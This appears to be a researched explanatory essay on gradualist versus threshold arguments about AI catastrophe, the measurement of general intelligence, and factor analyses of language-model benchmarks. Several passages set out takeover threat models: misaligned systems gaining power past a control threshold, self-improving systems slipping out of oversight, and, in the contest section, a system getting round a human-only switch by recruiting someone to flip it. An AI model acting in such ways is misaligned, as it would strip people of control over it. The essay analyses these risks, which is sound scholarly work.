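# Is intelligence a single scale without a threshold, and can gradual AI progress still end in catastrophe?

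## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The gradualist argument is a reply to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster. People who make it hold that intelligence increases by degrees, from devices as simple as a thermostat, through the AI systems now in use, to future systems that would outperform people at almost everything. They conclude that nobody should expect a sudden catastrophe, because no point along the way is special. Their critics' answer, called the accumulation reply here, is that even a smooth rise can end badly, because small increases add up or push a system past a tipping point.

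Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating evidence that AI improves smoothly as evidence that AI is safe. That inference needs an extra premise, which people seldom state.

### The thermostat

The thermostat at the bottom of the ladder comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he asked when it makes sense to credit a machine with beliefs. He argued that doing so is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. His example was a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed three beliefs to it (the room is too hot, too cold, or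 OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. McCarthy granted that nobody needs to credit a thermostat with beliefs or goals to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke.

He succeeded. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, the philosopher John Searle called the claim his favourite of all the exaggerated claims about computers. Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy gave him the list of three.

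The paper supports the gradualist's view less than the ladder suggests, though. Crediting a thermostat with beliefs, as McCarthy did, does not place it on a scale of intelligence. He also insisted on ascribing mental qualities separately, rather than as a single "mind", because the machines of his day had few of them and different machines had different ones. And some of the steps upward in his examples look more like adding new parts than adding more of the same thing. When a stuck valve in his house kept the hot water flowing, the heating system could not detect that its command had failed. A better system, he wrote, would know whether its actions had worked, report the failures and adapt to them.

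Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes a similar spectrum for goal-directedness. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that also works the windows. A system much further along buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace doubts that this spectrum has only one dimension. A system's tendency to make itself more coherent may be separate from how consistently it judges its options.

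### Words that need keeping apart

General intelligence here means the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. People disagree about whether one number can measure it. Capability is narrower and easier to observe. It is what an AI system can do when it tries, as shown on tasks. Power is how far the system can change the world, and it depends on access as well as capability. If one thermostat controls a bedroom heater and an identical one controls the cooling pumps of a chemical plant, they are equally capable, but the second has much more power.

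A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a small further increase produces a different kind of behaviour or outcome. A discontinuity is a jump in a measure far above what its earlier trend predicted. People often confuse the two, but a threshold can be crossed without a discontinuity. With McCarthy's thermostat, the room warms gradually, with no jump in temperature, and the heat turns off at one degree above the setting. Continuous progress is progress without jumps, and it can still be very fast.

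Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This definition of catastrophe excludes many harms that are also worth preventing.

### The gradualist argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is one quantity.
2. That quantity rises without a break, from thermostats through AI systems less able than people to systems more able than people.
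3. The systems built so far have caused no catastrophe.
4. A catastrophe would need a break in the rise.
5. So nobody should expect a catastrophe.

The premises are independent of one another. Someone who thinks intelligence is a bundle of different abilities rather than a single quantity can still hold that each ability has grown smoothly. Someone else can accept the single quantity but deny that it has risen without a break, perhaps because humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and very different histories. A third person can accept that intelligence is one quantity, that it has risen without a break, and that there has been no catastrophe so far, and still deny that a catastrophe requires a break.

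The conclusion follows from only two of the premises, that the rise is unbroken (2) and that catastrophe needs a break (4). The claim that intelligence is a single quantity (1) specifies what is rising. The clean record (3) is rather weak supporting evidence, because it covers systems less intelligent than the ones people worry about, and because nobody would be alive to consult it if an earlier system had caused human extinction.

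The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, and in particular on the meaning of "break". If a break is a discontinuity in intelligence, the premise is a substantive claim about how disasters happen, and a doubtful one, since plenty of quantities cross thresholds without jumping. If a break is any change in kind, including a change in who controls what, the premise is close to trivially true, because human extinction is a change in kind. But then the premise that intelligence rises without a discontinuity no longer rules out a break, because it is only about intelligence. The argument looks compelling if one uses the second meaning to judge premise 4 and the first to draw the conclusion.

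### The accumulation reply in steps

The reply can take the same form.

6. Capability can rise without a break, and the power of AI systems rises with it as people give those systems more access.
7. Whether humans keep control of the future depends on whether the power of misaligned AI systems stays below some threshold.
8. A quantity that rises smoothly can cross a threshold, just as a quantity that jumps can.
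9. So a catastrophe does not need a break in the rise of intelligence.

The last line is the denial of premise 4. The reply is compatible with the rest of the gradualist's view, so someone who believes that intelligence is a single scale and that AI progress is smooth can still accept every step.

The argument gives a reason for concern, but it does not show that a catastrophe will happen, or even that one is likely. For that, its defenders would have to show that the threshold, which nobody has located, is within reach, that the systems approaching it are misaligned, and that nobody will stop them in time. Grace makes a similar objection to arguments for AI risk. She points out that the pressures pushing AI systems towards goal-directed behaviour have some finite strength, and that disaster would take some particular amount of goal-directedness. Without an estimate of either, nobody can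 tell whether the pressures are strong enough.

The gradualist would do better to replace premise 4 with the premise that, if progress is gradual, people will notice mistakes and correct them before they become irreversible. This version survives the point about thresholds, because people who see water rising toward a flood wall can build the wall higher. But the argument then depends on how fast people respond, and gradual progress doesn't show whether they will respond fast enough.

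### Do people argue this way?

There is now some systematic evidence about where the reasoning of optimists and pessimists on AI risk diverges. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) extracted chains of reasoning about AI risk from transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many prominent figures in AI. Two language models worked through the text independently, and a third reconciled their results. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, the future, causes, definitions or values, and marked whether the speaker had stated it or left it implicit. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the points where the reasoning first diverged.

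Yann LeCun, one of the optimists and then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an argument close to the improved version of the gradualist one. He argued that superintelligence will arrive through a series of incrementally smarter systems. Developers will first build something as smart as a cat and then work upward, adding guardrails as they go. He compared this to turbojets, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement. He also held that "doomers" wrongly assume a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over.

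Truong and colleagues contrast this with the reasoning of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun's description of a doomer does not fit Yampolskiy, whose argument involves no sudden event. In it, AI systems keep improving and eventually modify themselves. He worries that an existential failure allows no second chance, so lasting safety would require enormously complex software to have no bugs for a century or more.

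The belief that LeCun describes, in a sudden break, is one of several routes to pessimism about extinction risk. The researchers grouped the chains on extinction risk by mechanism, and one group, about how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge, includes 35 pessimistic chains. Nine of them share a mechanism whose summary mentions a sudden transition. Another eleven are about technology in general advancing faster than human wisdom and oversight, ten are about self-improving systems that slip out of control, and four are based on the idea that more capable systems do more damage when they fail. In that last mechanism, the danger builds up without any sudden jump. Self-improvement could be abrupt, though, so nine is probably an undercount of the chains that involve a sudden break.

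The 21 optimistic chains are also more mixed than the numbered argument suggests. In the largest group, ten chains, speakers observe that current progress is narrow and gradual, but add that true general intelligence may require major breakthroughs. They are reassured because they think a break from gradual progress is necessary and see none coming, not because they expect an unbroken rise. Only two chains include the claim that a gradual process lets developers add controls at each stage.

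These counts need some caution because podcast guests don't represent any particular group, and the mechanisms are language models' summaries of what the guests said. The results also depend on the details of the method. In an earlier version of the analysis, the clash between LeCun and Yampolskiy had a single root, whether anyone can control such systems by design. In the later version, it has three: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for guardrails to keep pace, whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones, and whether the long history of successful countermeasures applies where there is no second chance. I would not put much weight on any claim about which disagreement is deepest.

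The broader pattern is more reliable. Truong and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction risk with 106 pessimistic ones. About 40 percent of the root disagreements were over claims about causes, 26 percent over forecasts, 19 percent over present facts, and only 4 percent over definitions. Present facts were still the most common kind of premise in the speakers' reasoning, at 39 percent. So the two sides mostly disagree about how things work and where they are heading, which includes premise 4, and rarely about what words like "intelligence" mean. The earlier version of the study also found that about half of all causal premises went unstated, which may help explain why premise 4 is so seldom discussed.

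Like LeCun, a 2026 essay in the online magazine *Persuasion* attributes a belief in a sharp transition to people worried about AI.

The history of the subject makes the attribution understandable. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many projects to advance roughly together. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished slow, moderate and fast transitions from human-level to far superhuman machines, and judged a slow one, over decades or longer, the least likely. In 2018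 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output would complete a doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which is slow only by comparison with a faster takeoff. Christiano expected continuous progress and remained worried. By 2022, when Grace wrote out the standard case for catastrophe to look for holes in it, the final step allowed for two routes. Superhuman AI systems with bad goals might destroy humanity rapidly, or they might gradually come to control the future by accruing power and resources.

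## Can every mind be placed on one scale of intelligence?

Most people would agree that a cat is more intelligent than a frog, but fewer would be confident comparing an octopus with a parrot. A chess computer is even harder to place, because it beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. The gradualist's first premise, that intelligence is one quantity, implies that every such comparison has an answer, so anyone who defends it needs to give a rule for finding those answers.

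### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt at such a rule is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The two AI researchers, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it includes a reward signal that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

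Their formula adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
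- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The measure needs weights because E contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

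The formula ranks some agents in the order one would hope. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, one that also remembers its previous moves scores higher again, and one that looks two rewards ahead does better still. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, scores highest, but no real computer could run it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, scores below the simple table-keeper. It plays chess superbly but fails in nearly every other environment, and chess has little weight in the formula because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter claimed that the measure allows direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale".

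They could not say where humans fall on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Nor can anyone calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to approximate it and acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

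The weights are a more serious problem than uncomputability, since an uncomputable definition can still be a good one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection has some force, since a rule for choosing between hypotheses does not obviously tell us how much success in each environment should count. The choice of weights matters a great deal, because an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), performance in environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

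A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, which here is set by the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits can multiply or divide a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

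Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that starts with the same action as AIXI, the supposed ideal, and gives the full reward to any agent that starts differently. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Measured by that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can get arbitrarily close to the top score. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

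Their reference machines are contrived, as they said themselves, and sensible choices may well give similar results for most agents. But nobody has found a principle for identifying the sensible ones. One could require that a machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Measuring intelligence this way therefore involves a judgement about which environments matter.

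### Rankings with and without weights

The same problem appears with only three types of task. Suppose three AI systems get the scores below for writing proofs, programming and handling unfamiliar objects, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns give each system's weighted average under two sets of weights.

| System | Proofs | Programming | Objects | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
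|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A scores higher than B under the first set of weights and lower under the second, although neither system has changed. If proofs and programming always get equal weight, the ranking reverses when the weight on handling objects crosses a third of the total. Nothing about A or B determines whether that weight should be above or below a third.

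The ranking depends on the averaging method as well as the weights. With equal weights, A and B tie on the ordinary average, at 0.67. Someone who thinks a bad weakness should count heavily might instead use the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Then B leads by 0.66 to 0.55. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of ordinary averages to score artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is about as capable as people in all areas. Ordinary averages let strengths make up for weaknesses, which probably inflates the scores of leading models. The paper proposes a score that combines results under a range of rules, from lenient to strict, but acknowledges that this score cannot fully capture general intelligence either.

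System C does better than A and B on every task, so it ranks first under any weights and under any rule that gives credit for doing better. Economists say that one profile dominates another when it is at least as high on every task and higher on at least one, so C dominates both A and B. If neither of two profiles dominates, some weights will favour one and other weights will favour the other. So there can be a fact about whether C is more capable than A, even if there is no fact about whether A is more capable than B.

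Leike and Hutter also proved that if every computable environment counts as a task, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that leads both to a point where their actions differ, then rewards one of them forever and the other never. Even C would lose to A in an environment that rewards only doing what A does. Few people would care about that environment, but leaving it out is a decision. A claim that one mind dominates another therefore always depends on a list of tasks, and whoever makes the claim should be able to explain what the list is for.

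### The case against a ladder

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make the fullest recent case against ranking minds in a line in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They call the view they reject the linear model. Their summary on Schwitzgebel's blog gives the familiar ranking, from nematode worms up through frogs, cats and apes to humans. People who think this way tend to place "narrow" AI, such as chess programs, below humans and superintelligence above them. The dispute is about the ranking rather than how fast intelligence grows. Even a prediction of exponential growth relies on the linear model, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that can increase.

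Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain partly that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting standard. People treated mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then it counted for less. They repeat a quip attributed to John McCarthy that as soon as something works, people stop calling it AI. This is a weak objection to the scale itself, because moving a reference point doesn't remove the scale, just as hills would still have heights if surveyors kept changing the mark for sea level.

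The vagueness objection is stronger. To get a single score, someone would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for being very bad at something important. One method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different number. Systems A and B show this with only three tasks, and real minds face vastly more.

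Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that the usual standard is anthropocentric. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human tasks such as spelling, so they could serve as the benchmark instead. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a person moved to the deep sea or interstellar space would quickly fail at almost everything they planned to do. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid this bias by basing their weights on computation instead of on any species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reply returns to the charge of vagueness, since they argue that an unbiased weighting is either hopeless or likely to yield many different composites, all equally plausible and all arbitrary.

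Their last objection, which they consider deeper, is that there may be no single thing for the score to measure. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is far from clear that this ability belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Including it makes the score a composite that people could have put together differently. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they can cope with everything an average person copes with.

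The strength of this objection depends on how closely abilities correlate across minds of all kinds. If they tended to rise and fall together, a single number would lose little information whichever weights one used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that it would, but say that a linear scale sacrifices a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Psychologists have long argued about a general factor in human test scores, but a factor found in humans need not exist in machines.

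They also accept some rankings. They grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. This comparison holds when the weights change, like the one between C and A. But they deny that all minds can be placed in a single non-arbitrary order.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and co-founder of *Wired* magazine, had made a broader argument nearly a decade earlier in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog. Kelly wrote that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, but science has no evidence of such a ranking. He compared the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, in which fish lead up to reptiles, mammals and finally humans. Biologists have abandoned that picture. Every living species comes from an equally long chain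 of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as evolved as a person. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human memory, but it is dim in other ways.

Kelly concluded from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that the expected takeover by superhuman AI is a myth. Neither conclusion follows from the animal examples. They show that many pairs of minds have no clear order, but a single dominant profile like C's is enough for "smarter" to mean something. To rule out such a profile, Kelly also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

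Even if this is true, a general AI system could lose to a specialised program at every task and still beat humans at every task, because humans are not specialists at most things either. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed. If everything has to fit into one skull, gaining one ability means giving up something else, but an AI designer can ease that limit by adding computers. Kelly was right that nobody had shown that one system could outdo people at everything, but he gave no good reason to think it impossible.

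Intelligence can vary by degree even if minds can't all be ranked on one scale. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which draws on the biologist Michael Levin's idea of a continuum of minds, describes intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. A system could move far through that space without a sudden jump, so gradualists could be right that intelligence has no threshold even if they are wrong that it is a single scale.

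A stronger version of the view holds that the intelligence of different minds can't be compared at all. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this intelligence pluralism and contrast it with the realist belief in a single capacity that all minds have to some degree. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method works in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where it is better to navigate by landmarks. A realist can answer that ants and forest animals are solving the same problem, finding a path, by different means. The pluralist replies that humans imposed the description "finding a path", and that different creatures in different surroundings have different problems.

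The three researchers point out a problem with taking pluralism that far. If any way of thinking that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that it would then be more useful to study other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to others.

### Larger than a human

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published a parody of arguments that machines cannot surpass people. Several of them worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* offers seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One of these, the argument from many dimensions, begins by noting that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight, volume, or perhaps the logarithm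 of girth multiplied by the square of height. Lamp posts, according to a footnote, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". But because there are infinitely many metrics, the mock argument goes, any future machine is bound to be larger than people on some and smaller on others, so predictions of supersized machines are not even wrong.

The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person by any measure that anyone would use, even though largeness has no official definition. So an argument that goes from "this quantity has many dimensions" to "nothing can exceed us in it" must be invalid.

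The parody does not show that AI systems will surpass human minds as ships surpass human bodies, by every usual measure. Measures of size tend to agree about very large objects, since something a thousand times heavier than a person is usually taller and bulkier too. Only evidence about AI systems can settle whether their mental abilities will likewise improve together. A critic can therefore accept the parody and still think that AI systems will continue to be like lamp posts, far beyond people in one ability but weak in others.

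In mid-2025, Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter *AGI Friday*, used the parody in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* He had earlier described human intelligence, from village idiot to supergenius, as a narrow band on a much longer spectrum, and had said AI might leap across that band before anyone noticed. Readers objected that AI had no single place on a spectrum, because it was already far better than people at chess and arithmetic and far worse at being a useful employee. Reeves answered that the single dimension was a simplification, but that overall capability was rising and people would eventually be unable to name anything AI did worse than humans. That moment, he said, might be as hard to date as the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

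This requires complete dominance, and Reeves saw that his own example doesn't meet that requirement, because chimpanzees remain better than adult humans at some specific mental tasks. He decided that this doesn't matter, since humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. At some point the chimpanzees' remaining advantages stopped mattering, even if nobody can say when.

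Reeves worked out the argument with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who began as his opponent, and the two largely converged. A commenter under the post, apparently Easwaran, describes what they still disagreed about. The commenter expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them. A capable system may learn to avoid its weaknesses, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will get tangled up in tasks it is very bad at. The commenter doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction on these grounds, but expects events to look weirder than most stories about AI, in which the machine smoothly solves every problem it meets.

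### What a contest requires

Because minds can't all be placed on a single scale of intelligence, both sides of the debate over AI risk have to revise some of their claims. People who warn about AI can't simply say that a machine could be as far above us as we are above ants. They need to specify which abilities they mean. They also need to specify which abilities would grow in an "intelligence explosion", since a self-improving system might improve quickly at programming but slowly at persuading people or running a factory.

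Without a single scale of intelligence, the gradualist loses the reassurance that AI would have to pass through a recognisably human stage and that people would see it coming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may be caught off guard if they expect AI to behave just like us before superintelligence arrives. AI systems could become superhuman at many things while still failing at tasks that any adult finds easy, and someone watching those failures would conclude that human level was a long way off.

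The accumulation reply doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because its threshold is a level of power held by misaligned AI systems. Oldenburg and colleagues found that realists about intelligence tend to worry about superintelligence, while pluralists tend to worry about separate harms in separate fields. That may well describe how researchers think, but neither view of intelligence requires the worry that tends to go with it. A pluralist who denies that humans are "more intelligent" than chimpanzees still has to explain why humans have the power to keep chimpanzees in zoos.

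In an actual contest, the situation determines the weights that the philosophers could not find. If control of some resource depends on proofs and programming, A beats B, and its clumsiness with objects makes no difference. To win such a contest against people, a misaligned system would need a large enough advantage in the abilities that decided it, and the access to use them. It would not need to surpass people at everything, a point that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has also made. But superiority in just any ability would not be enough, since pocket calculators have long surpassed people at arithmetic without being able to take control.

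Weaknesses can still matter, because the contestants partly decide how much each ability counts in a contest. People who knew that A was bad at handling objects would try to make the outcome depend on that skill, for instance by putting an important switch where only a hand could reach it. But a system that could plan would look for someone willing to flip the switch.

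## Do test results show one general ability?

As Chilson and Schwitzgebel conceded, a single number would describe intelligence well enough if abilities rose and fell together. Researchers can check whether they do by giving many minds many tests and seeing whether those that do well on one also do well on the others. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century. In the past few years, several groups have done it with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and most found that one statistical factor accounts for most of the differences in scores.

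### How a factor comes out of a table of scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 when the scores fit a rising line exactly, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and negative when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the correlations below, calculated across 591 language models. In the common sense test, models identify the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The word problems are school arithmetic, the history test involves reading difficult passages, and the last test covers statistics, algebra and econometrics.

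| | Common sense | Word problems | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.58 | | |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | |
| Maths knowledge | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Factor analysis is a way of checking whether one unobserved quantity, a factor, could account for correlations like these. It splits each score into two parts:

score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

If all the scores have the same spread, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only thing that connects two tests, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Each pair among the first three tests in the table therefore gives one equation, which makes three equations for three unknown loadings. Solving them gives loadings of 0.84 for common sense, 0.69 for word problems and 0.97 for US history. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.69 gives 0.58, the correlation between common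 sense and word problems in the table.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with the factor. For common sense, 0.84 squared is 71 percent. The average of the squares over all the tests is the share of variance explained, which here is also 71 percent. "Explained" means only that someone who knew each model's position on the factor could predict that much of the variation in scores, whatever caused it.

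The exact fit for three tests doesn't show that one factor is enough, because there are as many unknowns as equations. Adding a fourth test, maths knowledge, provides a check. Its correlation with US history implies a loading of about 0.80. It should then correlate with the word problems at 0.69 × 0.80, or 0.55, but the actual correlation is 0.80. The two maths tests share something that the single factor misses, and explaining it takes a second, smaller factor.

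Tests with high positive correlations will always yield a large first factor. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.49, for example, every test has a loading of 0.7 and the factor explains 49 percent of the variance. The share of variance explained is therefore almost another way of reporting the average correlation, and it doesn't add separate evidence that a single ability exists.

### People and other animals

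In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He proposed that a general factor, which psychologists now call *g*, contributes to performance on every test, alongside abilities specific to each test. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern. According to Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance. The remaining 50 to 60 percent comes from narrower abilities, such as short-term memory or visual processing, and from measurement error.

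The evidence from other animals is less settled. Ilić and Gignac cite reports of a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) cites pigeons and chimpanzees as species with several distinct abilities. Both claims can be true, since people have a general factor and distinct abilities too. Animal scores are also hard to interpret, because a dog that badly wants the treat may do better on every test than a cleverer dog that doesn't.

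Even clear evidence of a general factor in dogs and another in people would not put the two species on a common scale. Each factor describes how members of one species differ from one another, so neither provides a way to convert a dog's score into a human one.

### The factor in language models

Burnell and colleagues did one of the first studies of this kind, on 29 models released between 2020 and 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. They used results on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the data better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of a text. Together the three factors explained 82 percent of the variance.

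The three-factor description fitted rather poorly, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models, although a second method better suited to small samples produced similar groups. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and in a sample this small the true correlation could easily be zero. Models trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores and lower language modelling scores. This is some evidence against a single underlying ability, because a change in that ability should move all the scores in the same direction.

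Ilić and Gignac had many more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. They expected to find four narrower abilities underneath a general factor, as in people, but that structure did not work. A single factor did not fit well either. They settled on a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variance, a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of tests.

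The general factor looks stronger in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest this is partly because the models' scores are more reliable. Models don't get tired or distracted, and a typical test in their study had about 300 questions. The study's tests were also more alike than those psychologists give people, and none measured spatial ability. For that reason, they called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned expertise.

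The pattern has held up on newer models and harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, covering science, competition maths, programming and software tool use. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

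Differences between the tests probably help explain why Burnell and colleagues found three factors and the two later studies found one. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that directly measure how well a model predicts text or judges grammar, and these formed their own factor. The later studies had no such tasks. The language of the tests may also matter. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, found one dominant factor across eight tests in Danish, but their overall Danish ranking correlated at only about 0.5 with two mainly English leaderboards. Those comparisons covered just 12 and 15 models, so the true correlation could be a good deal higher or lower.

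### One number for 41 benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the rankings of models on different benchmarks also agree closely, with a median correlation of 0.73. The median was between 0.68 and 0.79 whether the paired benchmarks covered the same field or different ones. Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for summarising each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

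According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. An ordinary average would not work, because no model has taken every test and older tests become too easy. Suppose an old model has taken tests 1 and 2, and a new one has taken tests 2 and 3. Comparing the models on test 2 then shows how hard test 3 is relative to test 1. With enough overlaps, Epoch AI can estimate the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model together.

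Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same gain takes about 13 points.

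The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is about 15 percent higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15 percent more capable, just as 15 degrees Celsius isn't 50 percent hotter than 10.

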